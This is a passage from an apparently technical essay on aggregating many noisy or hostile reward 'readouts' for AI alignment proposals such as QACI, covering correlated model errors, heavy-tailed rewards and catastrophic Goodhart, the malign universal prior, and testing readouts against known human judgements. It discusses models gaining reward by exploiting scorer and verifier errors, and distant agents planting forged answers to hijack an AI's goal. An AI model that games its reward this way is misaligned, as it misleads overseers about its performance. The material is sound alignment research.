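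Later work agrees. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble whose members share a bias grows, it converges to the behaviour that is best for the biased average reward. In the notation used here, the u terms vanish and c(*a*) remains. Much of the practical research has aimed to reduce the computing power that ensembles need. A review in *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that share one large network and differ only in small added parts, and methods that merge several reward models into one by averaging their parameters. But sharing a network gives the members another common source of error.

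### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same errors, even though different companies train them separately. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the three wrong options. Two models would agree this often if they gave a shared wrong answer in 40% of these cases and guessed in the rest. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the rate of agreement was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

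Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. Errors had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. At that level, averaging any number of models reduces error no more than averaging about 1.5 independent ones would. The true correlation is probably lower, because the researchers measured every model's error against the same human rating, so any quirk in that rating looks like an error that all the models share.

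Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. The measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest excess possible:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

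A comparison of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Shared mistakes also affect how models grade other models. One grader from the Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Across nine graders, models that made mistakes similar to the grader's received higher marks, even after correcting for accuracy.

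*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made their errors independently, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. But when several of the models in the study were wrong about a question, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that models asked separately for trading advice also tend to agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper on evaluation panels called *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By the variance formula, nine judges are worth two independent ones if their average correlation is about 0.44.

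Correlations this high wouldn't be surprising among models trained on much the same text. Programs drawn from a simplicity prior share no such training, so their correlation could be far lower. But a correlation of only 0.0001 already raises the required share of informative readouts from 0.3% to 3%, and nobody seems to have measured the correlation for programs of this kind.

Agreement between models can still be useful when their errors differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that taking the most common answer from a panel of separately trained models can select correct solutions better than a reward model that grades each step of the reasoning. The paper identifies low correlation between the models' errors as the decisive condition. Researchers can check that condition in mathematics because they know the right answers and can therefore see which models fail together.

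## Loud and hostile readouts, and the choice of combination rule

A loud readout, whose scores vary far more than the others' do, can decide the average even when all the rest err independently. Such a readout isn't necessarily faulty, because utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by a thousand leaves the person's choices unchanged but makes those utilities a thousand times louder in an average. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, therefore recommends rescaling reward functions before averaging them. Otherwise a function with 1% of the weight can count as much as one with nearly all of it if its numbers are a hundred times larger. He adds that a function can also be loud because it is easy to satisfy. An AI that maximizes an average of many functions will put its effort into those it can most easily raise to high values.

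### Equalising the scales

The simplest repair is to rescale every readout so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1. QACI does something close to this by accepting only scoring functions with values between 0 and 1. Another repair is to give all readouts the same variance across the actions. Philosophers face the same problem when they weigh ethical theories without knowing which is right, and William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord have defended equal variance as the fairest solution. A third repair is the fixed budget of votes that Leake suggested.

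These repairs treat picky readouts very differently. Take 1,000 actions and two readouts, one that approves a single action and one that approves half of them. The table gives the gap between an approved and a rejected action after each repair:

| Repair | Readout that approves one action | Readout that approves 500 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal variance | 31.6 | 2 | 16 |
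| Fixed budget of votes | 1 | 0.002 | 500 |

Equal variance makes the picky readout 16 times as loud as the other, and a fixed budget makes it 500 times as loud. The imbalance grows with the set of actions. If the actions are all strings of 1,000 bits, a readout that approves only one string has a gap of about 10¹⁵⁰ under equal variance, so a single meaningless readout like this would determine the result. Armstrong says all the standard methods introduce small distortions but remove the problem of loudness entirely. That seems right for a short list of options, but over a set as large as QACI's, only the first repair keeps the distortion small.

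Giving every readout equal variance strengthens the signal if the correct readouts are picky, approving very few actions, while the meaningless ones approve half. But nobody knows in advance which readouts are picky, and a picky readout can be a very short program, such as one that compares a command with one stored string.

Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 stops a readout from being too loud, but an informative readout can still be too quiet. If the person who writes the scoring function in QACI scores the good action only 0.05 above the others instead of 0.5, the average needs ten times as many informative readouts.

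### Averages that don't settle

Without a cap, an average may fail to become more reliable as it includes more readouts. Suppose the chance that a readout's score exceeds t is 1/t^α for large t. The largest of N such scores is then around N^(1/α), and dividing by N gives its contribution to the average:

| α | Largest of a million scores | Its contribution to the average | Contribution of the largest of a trillion |
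|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 1 million | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 1 trillion |

When α is above 2, the noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readouts, as in the earlier calculations. Between 1 and 2 it shrinks more slowly. At 1 it doesn't shrink at all, and below 1 adding readouts makes the average noisier. For the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with α equal to 1, the average of a million independent draws varies exactly as much as a single draw.

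Distributions like these are called heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−kt). A bell curve falls much faster, so it has light tails.

Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward from a single reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is 0 when the behaviour is unchanged. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while the divergence stays arbitrarily close to 0.

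A new model can earn a much higher average reward than the original while diverging little from it, by very rarely giving an answer with an enormous reward. Suppose the original model's answers exceed a reward of t with probability 1/t³, so that one in 10¹⁸ exceeds a million. If the new model gives such answers once in 100,000 times, its average reward rises by at least 10, but its divergence from the original is only about 0.0003. If the enormous rewards come from errors in the scorer, the new model's answers may be no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has light tails and no upper limit, then weakening the penalty on divergence raises the true value without limit.

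Two open reward models showed little sign of heavy tails. The rewards for 16,000 answers by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. An automated search found some high-scoring strings of text, but the original model was so unlikely to write them that producing the best one 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

A bounded reward prevents the failure, but a bound can misrepresent what people want. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI that trades shares. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so if the reward stops rising or falling beyond some point, the AI gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. QACI's cap carries the same risk, because a person who rates an ordinary bad outcome at 0 can't give extinction a lower score.

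### Which tails are dangerous

Later work covers the cases between the extremes. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) considers best-of-n selection when the true value is bounded and the score equals the true value plus an independent error. As n grows, the true value of the winner approaches the maximum if the errors follow a bell curve, but levels off below the maximum if they fall off exponentially on both sides. In the exponential case, if half the answers are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and the errors have a scale of 1, even an extremely high score means only a 73% chance that the answer is good. With heavier tails, the winner's true value eventually returns to that of an answer picked at random.

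The decline can come very late. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues saw a clear decline when the tail exponent was between 2.5 and 6 but none when it was 30, although theory predicts one there too. So a score that keeps improving results up to 512 candidates may still fail at a million. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model on real data, late declines were rare and all occurred in code generation.

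Gui and colleagues also point out that best-of-n depends only on the order in which the scorer ranks the answers. Capping or compressing one scorer's values therefore can't change which answer is selected, unless the cap creates ties. But compressing each readout's scores before averaging them can change which action comes first, so capping can protect an average from loud readouts.

Errors that depend on the true value can be worse than heavy tails alone. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case in which the largest errors tend to occur where the true value is lowest. The average true value is 1, but among options whose score is more than ten times the smallest possible error, it falls to roughly 0.01 when the tail exponent is 3 and roughly 0.0001 when it is 5, so a lighter tail does more damage here. When value and error both follow bell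 curves, and the value varies more than the error, selecting for higher scores keeps raising the true value even if the two are correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several measures of the same goal could help, but leave this for future work.

Other researchers change how the AI uses a heavy-tailed score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers. They prove that for a broad class of heavy tails, a fixed limit on this divergence also limits how far the reward can rise, though this doesn't guarantee that the answers are good. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the shape of the tail to decide whether to trust the highest scores or treat them cautiously.

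### Armstrong and Demski on mixtures of goals

Even if every readout has the same range and none has extreme scores, an AI that maximises the average could sacrifice what people value to score higher on readouts that don't track it. The AI alignment researchers Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski have debated how serious this problem is.

Armstrong (2018), in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, argues that averaging works well if the AI's goal reflects everything its designers know, including what they are unsure of. He imagines 1,005 things that people might care about. The AI knows that five matter, and that 100 of the other 1,000 do, but not which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 units, and spending x units on something raises it from 0 to √x. If its goal covers only those five, it spends 200 units on each and nothing on the rest. If its goal is the expected average of all 105 things that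 matter, it spends something on everything.

Armstrong then makes some of the uncertain things take 40 times the resources to increase, and the AI almost neglects them. He considers this a mistake, since people may regard the loss of even one important thing as a disaster. To build that concern into the goal, he has the AI maximise the expected value of whichever of the 105 things is lowest. If 40 things need the extra resources, the chance that at least one of them matters is about 98.5%, and the AI then raises all 1,005 to nearly the same level. When a commenter asked about adversaries, he conceded that the model doesn't really deal with them.

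Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, replies that a mixture of slightly wrong goals is just another slightly wrong goal, so it is unclear why hard optimisation of the mixture should be any safer. Even if the true utility function has a substantial weight in the mixture, that weight "determines a ratio at which trade-offs can occur", not a share of the resources. Suppose the true function has a weight of 40%, one action scores 1 on it and 0 on all the other functions, and a second action scores 0 on it and 1 on all the others. The first action averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the AI chooses the second and gives up everything that people value. Only a weight above one half guarantees that this can't happen.

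Demski grants that the real situation should be better than this worst case, because functions that were weighted by how well they fit the same evidence will score many things similarly. But they do so mostly in familiar situations. An AI that searches hard will look at unfamiliar ones, where the scores vary more, and may find an option that most of the functions score extremely high and the true one scores as terrible.

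Armstrong answered in the comments that the limit of one half applies only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. If losing the last of something important is very bad, the AI will avoid taking all of it. He developed this in "When Goodharting is optimal", with a robot that is 50.1% sure it should stand on a square to its left and 49.9% sure it should stand on one to its right. With linear rewards, it goes left and stays there forever. Armstrong argues that neither reward function gives a reason to reject this policy in advance, if each was equally likely to be the favoured one. With even slightly diminishing returns, the robot keeps visiting both squares.

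How much diminishing returns help depends on how strong they are. Suppose the AI divides a fixed stock of resources between the true function and all the others, which agree on a single use for the rest:

| Value of a share x of the resources | True function's share with 40% of the weight | With 1% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 |
| √x | 31% | 0.01% |
| log x | 40% | 1% |

With the square root, a true function with 1% of the weight gets a ten-thousandth of the resources. It gets more with the logarithm, but only because the logarithm falls without limit as x approaches zero, so no gain elsewhere can make up for leaving a function with nothing.

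Armstrong's answer therefore conflicts with the cap on scores. Under a cap from 0 to 1, a readout with 1% of the weight can lower an action's average by at most 0.01, even if the action destroys everything people care about. Without the cap, it could score the action at −1,000 and lower the average by 10, which would probably prevent the action. But then a meaningless readout could do the same to any action, including the good one. An AI can let every readout give scores this low only if few of them are meaningless.

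The true function needs Demski's share of one half if all the other functions may favor the same bad action. The shares in earlier sections are much smaller because they assume that the other functions err independently. In that case, 0.3% of a million readouts is enough for a choice among a million actions. Demski doubts that one can make such a convenient assumption about options that an AI has found by searching hard.

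Armstrong's conclusion also requires that the set contain an ideal reward function, that the weights not penalise it, that the functions be on a common scale, and that the AI know about any diminishing returns. Armstrong considers the weights the hardest part, because an ideal function is probably complicated and a preference for simplicity counts against it, which is a problem for every proposal that uses a simplicity prior. Demski questions whether there is a true utility function, and whether a set of hypotheses that an AI can handle would include it. Armstrong replied that he defines the desired utility by a process that constructs it, so the correct one is in the set by definition. QACI similarly defines the goal as whatever the person answers.

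### Readouts that someone put there

Independent errors shrink in an average, but hostile readouts can all support the same action. If they hold a share h of the weight, score their chosen action at 1 and everything else at 0, they give that action a lead of h. Informative readouts with a share p, which score the good action D above the rest, give it a lead of pD. The hostile ones therefore win when

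h > pD

apart from noise. With D at 0.5, hostile readouts need only half as much weight as the informative ones.

In QACI, hostile readouts would come from agents who arrange to be found by the search. An agent could fill its part of the universe with copies of the question file and forged answers, in a form that short programs can decode. The file is long and random, which gives some protection, since a forger has to know what it contains. But a civilisation with enough computing power could simulate our world and read the file there. The signature that Leake and Persson require is too hard for the AI to compute, but a distant superintelligence with better computers might be able to compute it.

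The same worry arises for the universal prior, which predicts data by considering every program that could have produced them and giving shorter programs more weight. Christiano described it in a 2016 blog post, and Mark Xu set out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior Is Malign* (2020). Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings could evolve in a few of them. These beings might realise that someone elsewhere uses the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make a conspicuous part of their universe display the data this person has seen so far, followed by a false continuation that serves their own aims. A short program that reads off that part of their universe would then be one of the prior's hypotheses.

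This hypothesis could have more weight than the true one. An honest program has to describe our physics and then specify which of the countless places in our universe the data come from. A hostile program has to describe another universe and a conspicuous place in it, and the inhabitants then choose whom to imitate. Suppose both universes take equally long programs to describe, the honest location takes 100 bits, and the conspicuous place takes 20. If the inhabitants devote one part in 2⁵⁰ of their effort to this particular person, that adds 50 bits. The hostile total is 70 bits against 100, so the hostile hypothesis gets 2³⁰, or about a billion, times the weight. Nobody knows the real numbers, and if the honest location took few enough bits, the true hypothesis would have more weight.

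One reply is to penalise long computations, because a universe takes a great many steps to produce a civilisation. QACI uses only a mild penalty of this kind, which also falls on our own universe. Another reply is that a sensible AI can act as if it were not in anyone's simulation. If its decisions matter much more in the real world than in a simulated one, this is the better policy, and it also removes the incentive to simulate the AI. Critics note that this policy requires the AI to know what it values. An AI that is still working out its goal can't judge where its decisions matter most, and the attackers would be trying to influence how it works out that goal. It is also hard to write a formal rule that excludes simulations without excluding the real world.

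The argument is speculative. No real system can run the universal prior, so researchers disagree about whether the argument would affect any AI that people could build. QACI is more exposed to it than most designs because its goal is an explicit sum over computable universes, and even an AI with perfect judgement would have to include the hostile ones.

### A short list instead of one answer

When most sources are bad and may be hostile, no method can be sure of finding the right answer from the sources alone. Suppose a quarter of them are good. An adversary who controls the rest can divide them into three groups, each as large and as consistent as the good group, and have each group support a different answer. The four groups then look equally credible.

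Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant show in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017) that if a share α of the data is good and the rest is arbitrary, one can still find a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to correct. This is called list-decodable learning. The length of the list depends on 1/α, not on the amount of data. They also show that a small set of trusted data is enough to choose from the list.

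For a million readouts of which 1% are informative, this suggests a list of about 100 candidate scoring functions instead of one average. It works even if the other 99% are hostile, which would make an average useless. However, the guarantee requires the good data to resemble each other in a known way, so the informative readouts would have to agree closely about most actions. Their share may also be tiny under a simplicity prior. If it is one in a hundred trillion, the list could have around a hundred trillion entries. An AI that must return a single action also still needs someone to choose from the list.

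### Five rules on one case

To compare combination rules, suppose there are a million equally weighted readouts, of which 10,000 (1%) are informative, and 1,000 actions, one of which is good. The informative readouts give the good action a score of 1 and every other action 0.5. The other 990,000 readouts give each action an independent random score between 0 and 1. Suppose hostile readouts then replace some of these random ones, each giving its target action 1 and every other action 0.

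| Rule | Chance of the good action without hostile readouts | Hostile readouts needed to change this |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | almost 100% | about 5,000 |
| Highest median | almost 100% | about 10,000 |
| Highest product of scores | over 99.9% | 1 |
| Bargain over lotteries | 3% | gradual |
| Highest worst score | 0.1% | already random |

The mean does well, as expected from the earlier threshold. The good action averages 0.505 and the others about 0.5, a lead 17 times the typical noise.

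The median also works here, and it resists hostile readouts better because it isn't affected by how extreme a readout's scores are, even if they are in the millions. But it can fail where the mean works. If 600,000 of the meaningless readouts give every action 0.5, the median for every action is exactly 0.5, so the median can't distinguish the good action from the rest, while the mean still ranks it first.

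Demski mentions multiplying the scores instead of averaging them, with each readout's weight as an exponent. Under this rule it is never worth reducing one utility function to zero to benefit the others. The result is a weighted geometric mean, and *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* lists its treatment of zero as an advantage over taking logarithms, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. But when most readouts are meaningless, zeros can make every action's product zero. This happens even if each meaningless readout gives exactly zero to only one action in a thousand, because every action still collects about 990 zeros. Replacing every zero with 0.001 avoids this, but about 1,000 hostile readouts could then defeat the good action. Even without zeros, very low scores make the product noisier than the mean, so it needs about 5,400 informative readouts for this choice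 instead of about 2,100.

Bargaining treats the readouts as parties that must agree on an action or a lottery over actions. John Nash's rule, the best known, picks the lottery with the highest product of expected scores, assuming every readout gets zero if they fail to agree. Any single action gives many meaningless readouts very low scores, whereas a broad lottery gives each of them about 0.5, so the rule picks a lottery over several hundred actions. The good action has only about a 3% chance in this lottery, though that is 30 times its chance in a random draw.

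Bargaining makes more sense when the parties can divide something, like the galaxies in Bostrom's proposal. QACI's AI runs a single command, so it could divide resources this way only if that command launched another AI to do it.

Bargaining also rewards extreme demands. If 5,000 hostile readouts give zero to everything except one action, Nash's rule gives that action a chance of about 12%, four times what the good action gets from 10,000 informative readouts. For hostile locations, Leake and Persson consider Rose, a rule proposed in 2022 by a researcher who writes as Diffractor. Rose is meant to prevent a party from gaining by threatening damage that it wouldn't otherwise want to do. This could matter when the parties are superintelligences with the power to do harm. But Rose takes each party's scores as given and doesn't distinguish the 99% of parties that represent nobody. The readouts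 in this case involve no threats, so Rose offers no particular protection against the noise.

### Why worst-case rules fail on noise

The worst-case rule scores each action by the lowest score that any readout gives it. In the example, the good action wins one time in a thousand, no more often than if the action were chosen at random, even though the rule looks like the safest choice because a single very low score can keep an action from winning. Each action's lowest score comes from one of the 990,000 meaningless readouts and is around a millionth. The informative readouts never score anything below 0.5, so they don't affect the result. The winner is the action whose lowest score happens to be highest, typically about eight millionths.

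If the AI acts only when every readout gives an action some minimum score, it will practically never act. With a million readouts, the chance that a given action passes is about one in 10⁴³⁰, even if the minimum is 0.001. If the minimum is 0.1, seven random readouts are enough to reject the good action more often than not.

The rule still fails if meaningless readouts sometimes give zero, even when informative readouts give bad actions zero. Softening the rule doesn't help much either. If the AI ignores the lowest 1% of scores and uses the next lowest, the deciding scores in this example still all come from meaningless readouts.

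Armstrong (2021), in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, objects to worst-case rules for a related reason. Suppose a trillion trillion things might be essential, but only one of them is. A worst-case rule treats them all as essential, so if any of them is already in a bad state, the AI will give up any amount of ordinary value for a tiny chance of improving it. He argues that any good reason for using a worst-case rule is also information about which risks matter and how much, and that the AI could use this information to improve the average instead.

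A commenter gave a case that favours the worst-case rule. An opponent has hidden a few landmines among many possible places, and a driver has to choose a route. The opponent will try to predict the route, so the driver should plan for the worst placement, not an average one. This works because the opponent could really choose any placement in the set. Similarly, the cautious rules that Coste and colleagues used to combine five reward models worked because all five had learned something about which answers people prefer. A worst-case rule over readouts would need someone to remove nearly all the meaningless ones first.

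## How much ground truth it takes to find the informative readouts

None of the combination rules so far tests the readouts against cases where people already know the right answer. Even a few thousand such cases make it possible to discard bad readouts instead of hoping that they cancel out.

Suppose people have settled n yes-or-no questions, such as whether one outcome is better than another. A meaningless readout agrees with each answer with probability 1/2, and an informative one with probability 1/2 + g. Set a pass mark halfway between the two, so that a readout passes if it agrees with at least a share 1/2 + g/2 of the answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how often lucky runs occur, a meaningless readout passes with probability at most e^(−ng²/2). Among N of them, the expected number of lucky passes is at most N × e^(−ng²/2), which falls to one when

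n = 2 ln N / g²

For a million readouts and g = 0.1, this gives about 2,800 judgements. The inequality overestimates the number of lucky passes, and the expected number at that point is about 0.07. Squaring the number of readouts only doubles the judgements required, but halving g quadruples them.

| Readouts to choose from | Judgements needed if g = 0.1 | If g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 140,000 |
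| 1 million | 2,800 | 280,000 |
| 1 trillion | 5,500 | 550,000 |
| All programs of 100 bits | 13,900 | 1.4 million |
| All programs of 1,000 bits | 139,000 | 14 million |

Testing readouts against known judgements can find a single informative one, so the share that are informative no longer matters. Averaging a million readouts required about 3,000 informative ones to choose among a million actions. Under a simplicity prior, the weight of a single correct 100-bit program was too small for averaging by a factor of more than 10¹⁶, but 13,900 known judgements would be enough to identify it. The readouts' errors also don't have to be independent, because the expected number of uninformative readouts that pass by chance is the same even if many are copies of each other.

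The test requires every meaningless readout to agree with people only half the time. A misdirected readout, such as one of a fly's values, may agree more often, because flies and people both avoid fire. If some misdirected readouts agree with people 58% of the time and the informative one 60%, the gap is 0.02 and the number of judgements needed rises to about 69,000. The test also requires running every readout on every question. This is feasible for the roughly 100 candidates that list-decodable learning might produce, but not for 2¹⁰⁰ programs, and nobody can run QACI's readouts at all.

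### Learning the weights

One can also adjust the weights after each judgement instead of using a pass mark. Hedge, an algorithm for prediction with expert advice, starts with equal weights and multiplies a readout's weight by e^(−η) whenever that readout is wrong, where η is a small positive number. Hedge's error in each round is the share of the total weight on readouts that were wrong.

The proof that Hedge works follows the total weight, which starts at N. After T rounds, the total is at least the weight of the best readout, e^(−ηB), where B is the number of errors that readout made. If Hedge's errors add up to H, the total is also at most N × e^(−ηH + η²T/8), because each round with error h multiplies the total by at most e^(−ηh + η²/8). Comparing the two limits gives

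H ≤ B + (ln N)/η + ηT/8

With the best choice of η, Hedge's average error per round exceeds that of the best readout by at most √(ln N / 2T). Setting this bound to g/2 gives T = 2 ln N / g², the same number as before. For a million readouts, 2,800 judgements guarantee that Hedge averages at most 45% errors if the best readout averages 40%, even counting the rounds before Hedge has learned anything. With η at 0.2, a single informative readout typically holds half the weight after about 900 judgements.

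The guarantee holds for any sequence of questions, even one that an adversary chose. But it covers only the questions in the sequence.

### Familiar cases

Known judgements mostly concern familiar situations, so Demski's worry about unfamiliar ones applies here too. A readout could match an informative one in every situation similar to those the known judgements cover, but favour paperclips everywhere else. It would pass every test that the informative one passes. QACI's backwards-reading decoder has the same defect.

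More judgements help only if some of them concern cases where the readouts differ. If one judgement in a hundred does, people need to collect about 280,000 to get the 2,800 that help.

Automatic checkers of language models' answers have a similar problem. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such checkers, and nearly all the error rates they collect were measured on fixed sets of answers. In one study, a checker rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. It also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Gupta and Joshi suspect that fixed tests understate how often a model in training will find errors to exploit, but they know of no direct measurement of this.

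### Detecting, identifying and acting

With fewer judgements, one may be able to tell that some readouts are informative, but not which ones. Statisticians have worked out when detecting signals is possible but identifying them is not. Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, review a model that David Donoho and Jin introduced in 2004. It has N scores, most of them pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. A fraction N^(−ϑ) of the scores contain a signal that raises them by √(2r ln N), so a larger ϑ makes the signals rarer and a larger r makes them stronger.

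Readouts fit this model if their errors are independent. After n judgements, an informative readout's agreement count is on average 2g√n standard deviations above that of a meaningless one, so r = 2g²n / ln N. As N grows, the boundaries between the possible and the impossible become sharp:

- Detecting that signals exist requires r to exceed ϑ − 1/2 when ϑ is between 1/2 and 3/4, and (1 − √(1 − ϑ))² when ϑ is larger. When ϑ is below 1/2, much weaker signals are enough.
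- Finding most of the signals, with comparatively few mistakes, requires r > ϑ.
- Finding all of them with no mistakes requires r > (1 + √(1 − ϑ))².

The following table converts these boundaries into judgements for a million readouts with g = 0.1. They are only approximate for a finite set.

| Informative readouts in a million | To detect that some exist | To find most of them | To find exactly the right set |
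|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 240 | 580 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 120 | 460 | 1,700 |
| 10,000 | a handful | 230 | 2,300 |

The last column rises towards 2,800 as informative readouts become more common, because there are more of them to miss. The amount of ground truth given by the formula 2 ln N / g² is therefore enough to sort the whole set, however many readouts are informative.

Suppose 100 of the million readouts are informative and people supply 250 judgements. About 31 meaningless readouts will match at least 157 of the judgements by luck, and about 20 informative ones will too, for a total of about 51. If no readouts were informative, the total would be about 31 and would typically vary by only five or six, so an excess of 20 is good evidence that some are informative. But any one of the 51 is more likely to be meaningless than informative.

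Donoho and Jin's test, higher criticism, makes this comparison at many pass marks at once. It computes for each readout the probability π that a meaningless one would score as high, and then finds the largest value of

(number of readouts with probability π or less − Nπ) / √(Nπ(1 − π))

The test can be run without knowing the number or strength of the signals. *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (2011) credits Donoho and Jin with showing that the test reaches the best possible detection limit, which Ingster had found in 1999.

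Even slightly correlated errors make informative readouts much harder to detect. With 10,000 informative readouts in a million and independent errors, three judgements are enough in principle, since the informative readouts add 3,000 agreements to a total that typically varies by about 870. If the errors have an average correlation of 0.0001, counting agreements takes about 300 judgements to give equally strong evidence. Jin and Ke extend the theory to correlated noise, but only where each score is directly related to a few others in a known pattern. Their extension doesn't cover an error common to all the meaningless readouts.

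In some settings, one can act well without first identifying the informative readouts. Jin and Ke report that when useful features are rare and weak, a good classifier may have to include many useless ones to keep nearly all the useful ones. In the example with 250 judgements, if the readouts' errors are independent, the majority answer of the 51 that passed is right about 71% of the time on a new question of the same kind, although most of the 51 are meaningless. A single informative readout is right only 60% of the time, and the majority of the full million only 51%. Raising the pass mark to 165 typically leaves about three readouts, nearly all informative, but their majority is right only about 65% of the time.

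### When the value is easier to learn than the action

In other settings, acting well is impossible even with unlimited data of the same kind. *Policy Learning with Weak Signals* (Koch, Chou and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that run experiments on millions of users to decide, for each type of user, whether to change the product. The effect of the change on each type is no larger than a fixed multiple of the noise in its estimate, and adding more types doesn't reduce that noise.

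If the effects on different types are unrelated, no rule can reliably find the best policy. In the worst case, each effect is about 0.75 noise standard deviations in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. Deciding by the sign of each estimate is then wrong 23% of the time and loses about 0.17 noise standard deviations per decision, regardless of the number of types. No other rule has a smaller worst-case loss.

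Koch and colleagues prove that one can still estimate how much the best policy would be worth if the noise levels are known, because errors in estimating this total partly cancel across types. But the estimate improves extremely slowly as the number of types, K, grows. Its typical error shrinks in proportion to (ln ln K) / ln K, which is 0.19 for a million types and 0.12 for a trillion. An AI with faint, unrelated evidence about each of many decisions could therefore learn roughly how much good the best choices would do without learning which choices those are.

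Learning becomes possible if similar users respond similarly, because the estimates for one type then help estimate the effect on neighbouring types. In a simulation with 100 types arranged on a grid, deciding for each type from its own estimate alone got 45% of the signs wrong and captured 14% of the available value. The best smoothing method captured 46%. Two experiments at Netflix, with about 20 million and 15 million users, gave similarly noisy estimates, but smoothed policies did significantly better than making the change for everyone or for no one.

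Known judgements about values help with new situations only under a similar assumption. That assumption is reasonable for types of Netflix user who differ slightly in how long they have subscribed, but much less safe for actions that an AI finds by searching far beyond anything people have judged.

### Training on mostly random labels

In the calculations so far, the known judgements are correct, but image classifiers can learn even when most of their labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits, with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11 in 101 labels were right, compared with 10 by chance, but the network still classified 91% of new digits correctly. With harder photographs, networks tolerated 10 random labels per correct one on one dataset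 and 5 on another.

With more noise, the network needed more clean labels to reach 90% accuracy on the digits. It needed about 2,000 when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. This agrees closely with the square-root rule for averages, since the number of clean labels divided by the square root of the total number of labels is 13.5 in the first case and 14.0 in the second.

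Rolnick and colleagues explain the result by noting that each training step averages the corrections from a batch of examples. Random labels push equally towards every answer, so in a large enough batch they roughly cancel, leaving a smaller correction in the same direction as the correct labels alone would give. In another experiment they used 20 noisy labels per clean one and made some wrong answers more common than others. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one.

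The main qualification in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) is that where the wrong labels fall matters, as well as how many there are. Reward models behave much like the classifiers. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), models that learned from people's graded comparisons of answers were scored on a standard test where guessing scores 0.5. They scored 0.80 when 25% of the labels were random, 0.72 at 75% and 0.53 at 100%. Shifting the labels systematically made almost no difference, presumably because it mostly preserved the order of the answers.

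### Unreliable verifiers

Many language models now learn mathematics and programming by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each problem, an automatic verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. The verifier may be a script that compares the answer with a key, a set of tests run on the model's program, or another language model.

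Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found a threshold for how unreliable a verifier can be. Its true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Their theory predicts that training improves the model if

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

is positive, does nothing if J is zero and makes the model worse if J is negative. A verifier that is right with probability 1/2 + g on every answer has J = 2g. With a standard penalty on large changes, the training rule also multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by an exponential of its reward, just as Hedge does with weights.

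One experiment tested this on a three-billion-parameter model with about 10,000 programming problems, flipping the verifier's verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training.

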